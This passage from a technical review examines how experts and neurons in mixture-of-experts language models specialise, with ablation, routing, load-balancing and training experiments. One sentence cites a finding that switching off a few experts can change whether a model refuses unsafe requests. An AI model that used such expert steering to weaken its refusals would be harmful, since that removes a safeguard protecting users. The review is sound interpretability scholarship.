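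The neurons are necessary for the matching tests, but Zhou and colleagues did not report how a model without its maths neurons does on code, or the reverse. A model that could no longer write coherent text would also score zero on HumanEval. That could have happened here, because the removed sets included neurons that matter to several domains. In the 6.25% sets, only 28% to 40% of a domain's neurons were exclusive to it. Random neurons may also be too weak a control, as in the studies of language neurons. Removing neurons important to other domains, as Han and colleagues did for dense models, would settle whether the neurons are specific to their domains.

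Accuracy can also mislead. Removing medical neurons from the oldest Qwen model raised its score on a medical test from 14.6% to 46.4%. The original model had answered "maybe" to almost every question, and the damaged one mostly answered "yes" or "no".

Zhou and colleagues also tracked the importance of neurons through training. In OLMoE, the ranking of neurons typically had a correlation of 0.94 between one saved version of the model and the next, compared with 0.99 for the ranking of whole experts. Some of this difference is expected because an expert's total averages out changes in its 1,024 neurons. The T5 study controlled for this effect with random groups of neurons, but Zhou and colleagues report no such control. They did find that neurons kept changing rank even when routing hardly changed.

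*Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* tracks the Semantic Specialization Index during training. This single number, computed from sparse-autoencoder features, measures how far experts specialise by meaning. It did not rise steadily during training, and better models did not always have higher values. The study suggests there may be an optimal degree of specialisation, but following models through training can't establish this because many other things change at the same time.

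### One expert described in three ways

In an invented example, an expert with three neurons receives 1,000 tokens. The size of each neuron's contribution already includes the router's share, so the neuron's importance is that size times the square root of the number of tokens.

| Text | Tokens | Active neuron | What it promotes | Size of each contribution | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
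| LaTeX formulas | 400 | 1 | Closing brackets | 10 | 200 |
| Computer code | 400 | 2 | Closing brackets | 4 | 80 |
| Recipes | 200 | 3 | Names of herbs | 3 | 42 |

Herbst and colleagues rank passages by the size of the expert's output, so all the top passages contain LaTeX. The resulting label, "closes brackets in LaTeX", gets a perfect score on other top passages, but it covers only 40% of all the tokens the expert receives, so its F1 on them is at most 0.57. The broader label "closes brackets" would cover 80% and could reach 0.89.

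Lasy and colleagues would look for the features that lead the router to choose this expert and find formulas, code and cooking. Because these features fall into three clusters, they would describe the expert as serving unrelated features. Zhou and colleagues would find that neuron 1 is important for mathematics, neuron 2 for code and neuron 3 for recipes, if each passes the cut-off for its domain. They would call the expert mixed because it has neurons for three domains. If the expert had 50 neurons like neuron 1 and only a few like the others, it could be enriched for mathematics and still be mixed.

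All three descriptions are accurate, and they differ mainly in which rows and columns of the table they use. One real disagreement is whether the rows for LaTeX and code count as one task, because the expert promotes the same tokens in both, or as two features, because the text is different. The other is how much the weaker rows matter. A label that ignores recipes is a good summary of the expert's function if its outputs for them are too small to affect any prediction, but it is incomplete if the model needs the expert for recipes too.

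We could answer the second question by removing the whole expert and measuring how well the model still closes brackets in LaTeX, closes brackets in code and names herbs. A large loss on LaTeX alone would favour Herbst and colleagues' account, while losses on all three would favour Lasy and colleagues' account. We could also remove only neuron 1. If the model got worse at closing brackets in LaTeX but not in code, the neuron would be a better unit of analysis than the expert, as Zhou and colleagues argue. None of the three studies made this comparison.

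### Removing and forcing experts

The most direct experiments on single experts use small models built for the purpose. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained models with about 80 million weights on Wikipedia articles. Each of the eight layers has 1,024 experts, and the router selects four at a time. Each expert is a single neuron with its own place in the router. It computes one weighted sum of the running vector's entries, applies a non-linear function, and adds a multiple of one fixed vector.

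Ternovtsii and Bilak labelled the experts by the words their output vectors promote. About 15% had a clear single theme, such as words for time ("before", "after", "earlier") or European capitals. About 65% were moderately polysemantic. Ternovtsii and Bilak call the experts monosemantic "by construction", but an expert that writes in only one direction can still promote unrelated words.

They then intervened in several ways:

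- Blocking one expert for time lowered the probability of time words by about 34% on suitable prompts. Blocking one for places lowered the probability of place names by about 23%.
- Pushing the router towards the time expert raised the probability of time words on 43 of 44 prompts, including unrelated ones such as the start of a recipe. The median increase was 321%.
- Replacing the output vector of the place expert roughly halved the probability of place names on suitable prompts and changed nothing on control prompts.

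Replacing the vector is the best evidence that the expert's own output matters, because the router's choice at that layer stays the same. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this control is less useful because the router selects only four of 1,024 experts and would almost never have chosen the random one anyway. Blocking another expert that was in use would be a fairer comparison. Blocking the experts for numbers and for words such as "moreover" also had almost no effect, which Ternovtsii and Bilak attribute to the router seldom choosing them on the test prompts.

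These results show that a single expert can have a specific and predictable effect on the output. They are less informative about OLMoE or Qwen3, whose experts each contain hundreds of neurons and can do many things at once.

In larger models, researchers have mostly removed experts in groups. Chen and colleagues found the clearest division so far, which is between languages. Lasy and colleagues cite two other findings from 2026. *REAP the Experts* reports that a model can lose half of its experts and keep most of its ability on a specific task such as writing code. *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)activation* reports that switching off a small set of experts can change whether a model refuses unsafe requests. As Lasy and colleagues note, such results show that the experts take part in a behaviour, but the experts may do other things too.

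Zhou and colleagues compared removing whole experts with removing single neurons. They used their importance scores to delete the least important neurons across all domains, and tested the models on 11 tasks. In GLM-4.7-Flash, deleting a quarter of the neurons lowered the average score from 74.7 to 71.9, while deleting a quarter of the experts with the REAP method lowered it to 69.0. In Qwen3, where both methods deleted half, removing experts did better, with an average of 60.8 compared with 52.7 for the better neuron method. The two methods also use different scores to decide what to remove, so this isn't a clean test of neurons against experts.

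### Experts in combination

A token never depends on one expert alone. When the router selects four of 32 experts, as in gpt-oss-20b, it can choose 35,960 different combinations in each layer. Lasy and colleagues suggest that combinations, or the sequence of experts a token passes through, may be easier to interpret than single experts. Each of the three "social security" neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases, but all three were strongly active together only for that compound. Similarly, an expert for C code and spices could be part of a combination that the router uses only for C code.

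Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Specialization through Collaboration*, looked for experts in different layers that tend to be active on the same input. They used dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, to find recurring groups. The groups matched functions such as mathematical reasoning and processing syntax, and larger groups contained smaller ones. Tang and colleagues then used the groups to decide which experts to keep, and could remove up to half of them with little loss. Their method did 2.5% better than existing ones.

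This is compatible with all three accounts of single experts, since a group can have a clear function even if each member also belongs to other groups. Successfully removing unneeded experts shows that the groups help identify which experts matter. Showing that a group serves mathematics in particular would require a double dissociation, for example between the groups for mathematics and syntax.

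## Training experiments that strengthen or weaken specialisation

Researchers have trained mixture-of-experts models with different losses, batches, and numbers and sizes of experts to find out why the experts divide the work as they do. Some of these experiments give the model no information about subjects, so any division by subject arises on its own. In others, the loss directly rewards dividing the work by subject, so finding that division afterwards mainly shows that the training worked.

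### Balancing over small and large batches

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, tested whether load balancing prevents specialisation when a batch contains few subjects.

Large models train on many graphics cards, and each card processes a few of the texts in a batch. Most open-source training software calculates the balancing penalty separately on each card and then averages the results. A model can therefore learn from batches of millions of tokens while balancing its load over only a few texts. So we can't tell from OLMoE's large training batches how many tokens its load was balanced over.

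The penalty in these experiments was:

penalty = *N* × (sum of *f*<sub>i</sub>*P*<sub>i</sub> over all *N* experts)

Here *f*<sub>i</sub> is the share of tokens that go to expert *i*, and *P*<sub>i</sub> is the average probability the router gives it. Suppose one card has only maths, another has only code, and the router sends all the maths to one expert and all the code to the other, each with probability 1. The penalty on each card is 2 × (1 × 1 + 0 × 0) = 2, the highest possible. Averaging *f*<sub>i</sub> across the cards first makes both values 0.5 and lowers the penalty on each card to 2 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1, the same as for a perfectly even router.

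Qiu and colleagues pooled these values over different numbers of texts, each 4,096 tokens long. The models predicted text better with larger balancing batches.

| Total weights | Training tokens | Texts per balancing batch | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 4 → 512 | 7.347 → 7.198 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 |
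| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 → 128 | 5.862 → 5.779 |

Qiu and colleagues measured specialisation by recording how often tokens from each domain went to each expert. With small balancing batches, the frequencies were nearly the same for English literature, code and maths, and none was above 0.15. With large batches, many experts had a frequency above 0.2 on maths, whereas even use would give less than 0.07. Different kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts, which were seldom the most used for code. This division arose without domain labels in training. The evidence is only a record of routing, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the specialisation more rigorously.

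They trained the small-batch and large-batch models separately, so the comparison does not show that a model without specialisation can regain it. They also switched some models from small to large balancing batches partway through training, but report only the effect on loss and perplexity. In a run of 100,000 steps, perplexity was 7.383 with small batches throughout and 7.199 with large ones. Switching after 10,000 steps gave 7.283, only about half the improvement from using large batches throughout. The first tenth of training therefore had a lasting effect, which fits with T5's groups of neurons settling early.

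A larger batch contains more tokens and more varied ones. To separate these effects, Qiu and colleagues calculated the balance from a random sample of the whole batch, with the sample no larger than one card's share. Perplexity in the first setting was 8.041, almost as good as the 8.038 with the full batch, so variety accounts for nearly all of the gain. Making the small-batch penalty eight times weaker hardly helped (8.159). A different balancing method, which adjusts the experts' scores without a penalty, also did much better with large batches.

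These controls measured performance, not specialisation. The experiments show that varied balancing batches improve predictions and that large balancing batches make routing more domain-specific, but they do not show that more domain-specific routing causes the better predictions.

Large-batch balancing slowed training of the 43-billion-weight model by 5.8%, mostly because individual cards sometimes had an uneven load. Adding back a very weak small-batch penalty reduced the slowdown to 2.6% and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

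Qiu and colleagues suggest that small-batch balancing partly explains why models such as Mixtral show little specialisation by domain. Another possible explanation is that Mixtral's experts began as copies of one another. Xi Wang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the batch effect, which they have not tested by training models. All tokens in a small batch share a direction that changes from one batch to the next, and a router that has to ignore each of these directions in turn may never find the informative ones.

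### Losses that push experts apart

In *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewarded specialisation instead of removing an obstacle to it. They trained models with 3, 8 and 15 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese and maths. Every text had a label, either one of these three sources or one of 49 narrower topics.

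For each domain in a batch, they averaged the router's probabilities for all the experts. They then compared every pair of domains using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the formula behind the specialisation score that Herbst and colleagues used. The new term in the loss was:

penalty = average of −log(divergence) over all pairs of domains

If two experts have average probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for maths and 0.4 and 0.6 for English, the divergence is 0.03. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 for maths and the reverse for English, it is 0.53. The logarithm makes the penalty fall fastest when the probabilities for the two domains are still similar.

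The usual balancing penalty stayed in place. Li and colleagues show that total variety in routing is the sum of the variety between domains and the variety within them. The balancing penalty encourages variety without determining how much is between domains and how much is within them, and the new penalty increases the variety between domains.

| Total weights | Average score without the new penalty | With 3 labels | With 49 labels |
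|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 34.13 | 33.98 | 34.91 |
| 8 billion | 35.10 | 35.54 | 35.77 |
| 15 billion | 35.59 | 36.34 | 36.65 |

The scores are averages over seven multiple-choice tests, and the gains are small. About half of the largest model's gain with 49 labels comes from one science test, where its score rose from 29.83% to 33.56%. These percentages fit a test of 295 questions, which would make the rise 11 more correct answers. Li and colleagues report that the benefit grows with model size, but with 49 labels the middle model gained less than the smallest. The penalty slowed training of the largest model by about 2%.

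The loss rewards distinct routing, so more distinct routing is expected in these models. Li and colleagues also tested for an effect that the loss did not directly reward. They shuffled the router's weights in one layer, so that experts received tokens meant for other experts, and measured the rise in perplexity. In the 15-billion-weight model, shuffling mostly raised perplexity more after training with the new penalty, especially in one early layer with 49 labels, which shows that the experts had become harder to interchange. That alone does not show a division by subject, since experts for verbs and for punctuation would also do badly on each other's tokens.

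Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, tried to separate the experts' outputs as well as the router's choices. They did not train from scratch. They fine-tuned three existing models, including DeepSeek-V2-Lite and the 16-billion-weight Moonlight, by training small sets of added weights on 6,000 examples for each test. If *a* and *b* are the outputs of two experts for the same token, their penalty is:

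penalty = (*a* · *b*)² / (*b* · *b*) + (*a* · *b*)² / (*a* · *a*)

The first term is zero when the experts' outputs are at right angles. The second rewards the router for giving an expert very different scores for different tokens.

The two terms reduced Guo and colleagues' measure of overlap between experts by up to 45%, and the load stayed about as even as with ordinary balancing. Their method had the best accuracy in 29 of 33 comparisons with four other training methods. On a set of school maths problems, for example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored 50.9% after fine-tuning with their method and 44.8% with ordinary balancing. Fine-tuning without any balancing also tended to beat ordinary balancing, but left the load much less even. This fits Qiu and colleagues' results, because fine-tuning data often cover a single subject.

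Outputs at right angles are weak evidence of functional specialisation, because two experts could both process every kind of text and write their results in different directions. The penalty can also fall when an output gets shorter, even if the angle stays the same. For outputs of (2, 0) and (1, 1), it is 3, but halving the first output reduces it to 1.5. *Collaboration through Diversity and Specialization via Orthogonality for Improved LoRA-based MoE* (2026) uses a newer version, the squared cosine of the angle, which is 0.5 in both cases. This removes the effect of length, but two experts could still do the same range of work.

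### Smaller experts and shared experts

A model's design may also limit how far its experts can specialise. When a layer has only 8 or 16 experts, each has to handle many kinds of text, and several may have to learn the same common material. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems without using domain labels or a loss for specialisation.

DeepSeekMoE started from GShard, an earlier design, with 16 experts per layer and two active for each token. It split every expert into four smaller ones and made one of the resulting 64 a shared expert, which processes every token. The router chose seven of the other 63 for each token. This raised the number of possible combinations of routed experts from 120 to about 553 million, while the total size stayed at 2 billion weights, with about 0.3 billion active per token.

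After training on 100 billion tokens, the new design had a loss of 1.808 on The Pile, compared with 1.867 for GShard. It scored 16.6% on a test of factual questions, compared with 10.2% for GShard. GShard needed experts 1.5 times as large to reach the same loss. Each finer split of the experts improved performance, but changing the number of shared experts between one, two and four made almost no difference.

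Dai and colleagues tested whether their model's experts were redundant by blocking some of the highest-scoring experts for each token and letting the router choose from the rest. Their model's loss rose faster than that of the larger GShard model, although both had the same loss before the blocking. The smaller experts were therefore harder to replace, but the test does not show what any of them did.

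Blocking the shared expert and adding one more routed expert raised the loss from 1.808 to 2.414. Dai and colleagues infer that the shared expert holds basic knowledge that the routed experts lack. However, the rest of the network was trained with this expert always present, so removing it would probably raise the loss a lot whatever it computed. DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has shared experts, but its routed experts still included a standing committee, so shared experts evidently do not do all the common work.

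### Sparse routing and superposition

An expert with fewer features to store should need less superposition. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this with toy models like those of Elhage and colleagues. A dense model had to compress 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions and recover them. Three mixture-of-experts models divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

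Among models of equal total size, the dense model had the most superposition, measured as features per dimension, and superposition fell as the number of experts rose. The dense model also recovered the features most accurately, although its lead shrank as the other models gained experts.

The ranking of the three mixture models is less certain, because of how Chaudhari and colleagues define their measure:

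features per dimension = (1/*k*) × sum over experts of *p*<sub>e</sub> × (squared size of the expert's weights / its dimensions)

Here *k* is the number of active experts. The paper describes *p*<sub>e</sub> both as the probability that the router uses an expert and as the expert's average share after routing. The probabilities would add up to *k*, so dividing by *k* would be correct. But the shares add up to 1, and dividing them by *k* would lower the score artificially as *k* rises from 1 to 2 to 5 across the three models. The comparison between the dense model and the one with four experts is unaffected, since *k* is 1 in both.

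These three models also had nearly the same fraction of experts active, between a fifth and a quarter, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of that fraction. Even smaller models with two or three features provide better evidence. They had one, two or three experts, with one active, and again the models with more experts generally had less superposition.

Herbst and colleagues cite work by Chaudhari and colleagues alongside their own finding that sparser routing is associated with neurons that are easier to interpret, but the two studies measure different things. Herbst and colleagues tested single neurons, while Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature monosemantic if its direction does not overlap with those of other features, even if it is spread over several neurons.

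### Models built to have clearer neurons

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, designed a model called MoE-X in which few neurons are active at once. Its experts use ReLU, which leaves many neurons at zero, and its router prefers the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. Running every expert to count them would defeat the purpose of routing, so the router uses an estimate:

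expected number of active neurons = *D* × Φ(*μ*/*σ*)

*D* is the number of neurons in the expert. The router estimates the average (*μ*) and spread (*σ*) of the neurons' totals from the token and the expert's weights. Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. In an expert with 2,048 neurons, a ratio of −1 gives about 325 active neurons, and a ratio of −2 gives about 47.

Yang and colleagues first trained eight-layer models on written records of chess games. Chess is useful because the true state of the board is always known. Coverage is the F1 score of the best single neuron for each board property, averaged over properties. Reconstruction measures how well one can recover the board from the neurons.

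| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, better of two versions | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture-of-experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X had clearer neurons than the dense model without a higher loss. But coverage favours models with more neurons to choose from, and MoE-X had 16,384 across its eight experts, compared with 4,096 in the dense layer. MoE-X also started from the weights of a trained dense model, which may have given it an advantage.

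Compared with the ordinary mixture-of-experts model, MoE-X improved reconstruction but hardly changed coverage. Most of the improvement came from ReLU, and the special router added little. ReLU on its own raised reconstruction to 0.829 and cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166.

Monet, another design meant to produce monosemantic experts, uses far more of them and keeps each one small. In this test, its neurons were less clear than those of the dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect that how Monet calculates its routing scores ties the experts to one another. They were testing a competitor to their own model, and only on chess, so this is weak evidence about Monet's performance on ordinary text.

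They also trained MoE-X language models in two sizes, with 180 and 555 million active weights. The smaller model had a perplexity of 19.42 on web text, worse than the 18.36 of an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. The larger one did better than its counterpart, at 14.78 compared with 15.43. Results on three other collections were mixed, so MoE-X was not consistently worse. Automatic labels described the smaller model's neurons about as well as they described sparse-autoencoder features from GPT-2, and they described the larger model's neurons even better.

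The scores describe neurons, so they do not show whether the experts divided the work. A plot of the chess model's weights showed distinct clusters for four of the eight experts, which is only weak evidence that they did. Yang and colleagues built in the sparsity but did not choose what the neurons would respond to. OpenAI did the same with its weight-sparse transformers, which had clearer circuits but were less capable. In Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, by contrast, training assigns functions to the modules. A division of labour in such a model shows that modules can learn assigned roles, but not that they would have developed those roles without the assignment.

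### Whether the same division would form again

Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that AlexNet's colour division appeared in every run, and later retraining supported this. None of the experiments above shows whether a language model's division of labour also recurs, because they compare models trained in different ways. Testing that would require comparing several models trained in the same way from different random weights.

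The toy models of Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that starting weights strongly affect specialisation. In one experiment, the router initially sent five of 20 features to each of four experts. After training, each expert cleanly represented only the most important of its original five. Chaudhari and colleagues also trained 100 larger models from ordinary random weights and another 100 with features assigned to experts at the start. In the random models, an expert that cleanly represented one feature received about 10% of all inputs, but 67% of the inputs in which only that feature was present. In the models with assigned features, such an expert received all of the inputs in which only its feature was present.

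They counted how many clean features each expert had, but did not report whether the same features were grouped together in different models. There would be little reason to expect the same groupings, because the artificial features occur independently of one another. Colour features in photographs differ because later units combine them. The universal neurons in GPT-2 are closer to a real test of whether the same specialisation recurs across models, but they are single neurons in dense models and make up only a small percentage of the models' neurons.

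A direct test would have to allow for the arbitrary numbering of experts. One solution is to compare how many experts different kinds of text share, instead of matching experts between models. If maths shares many experts with code but few with law in one model, the same should hold in a second model trained from new random weights, whichever experts are involved.

Even close agreement would not show that the two models' experts compute the same things. Routers send similar vectors to similar experts, so two models that represent texts in similar ways should agree to some extent anyway. Researchers would also need to remove the experts that each model uses most for, say, maths, and check whether both models lose the same abilities.
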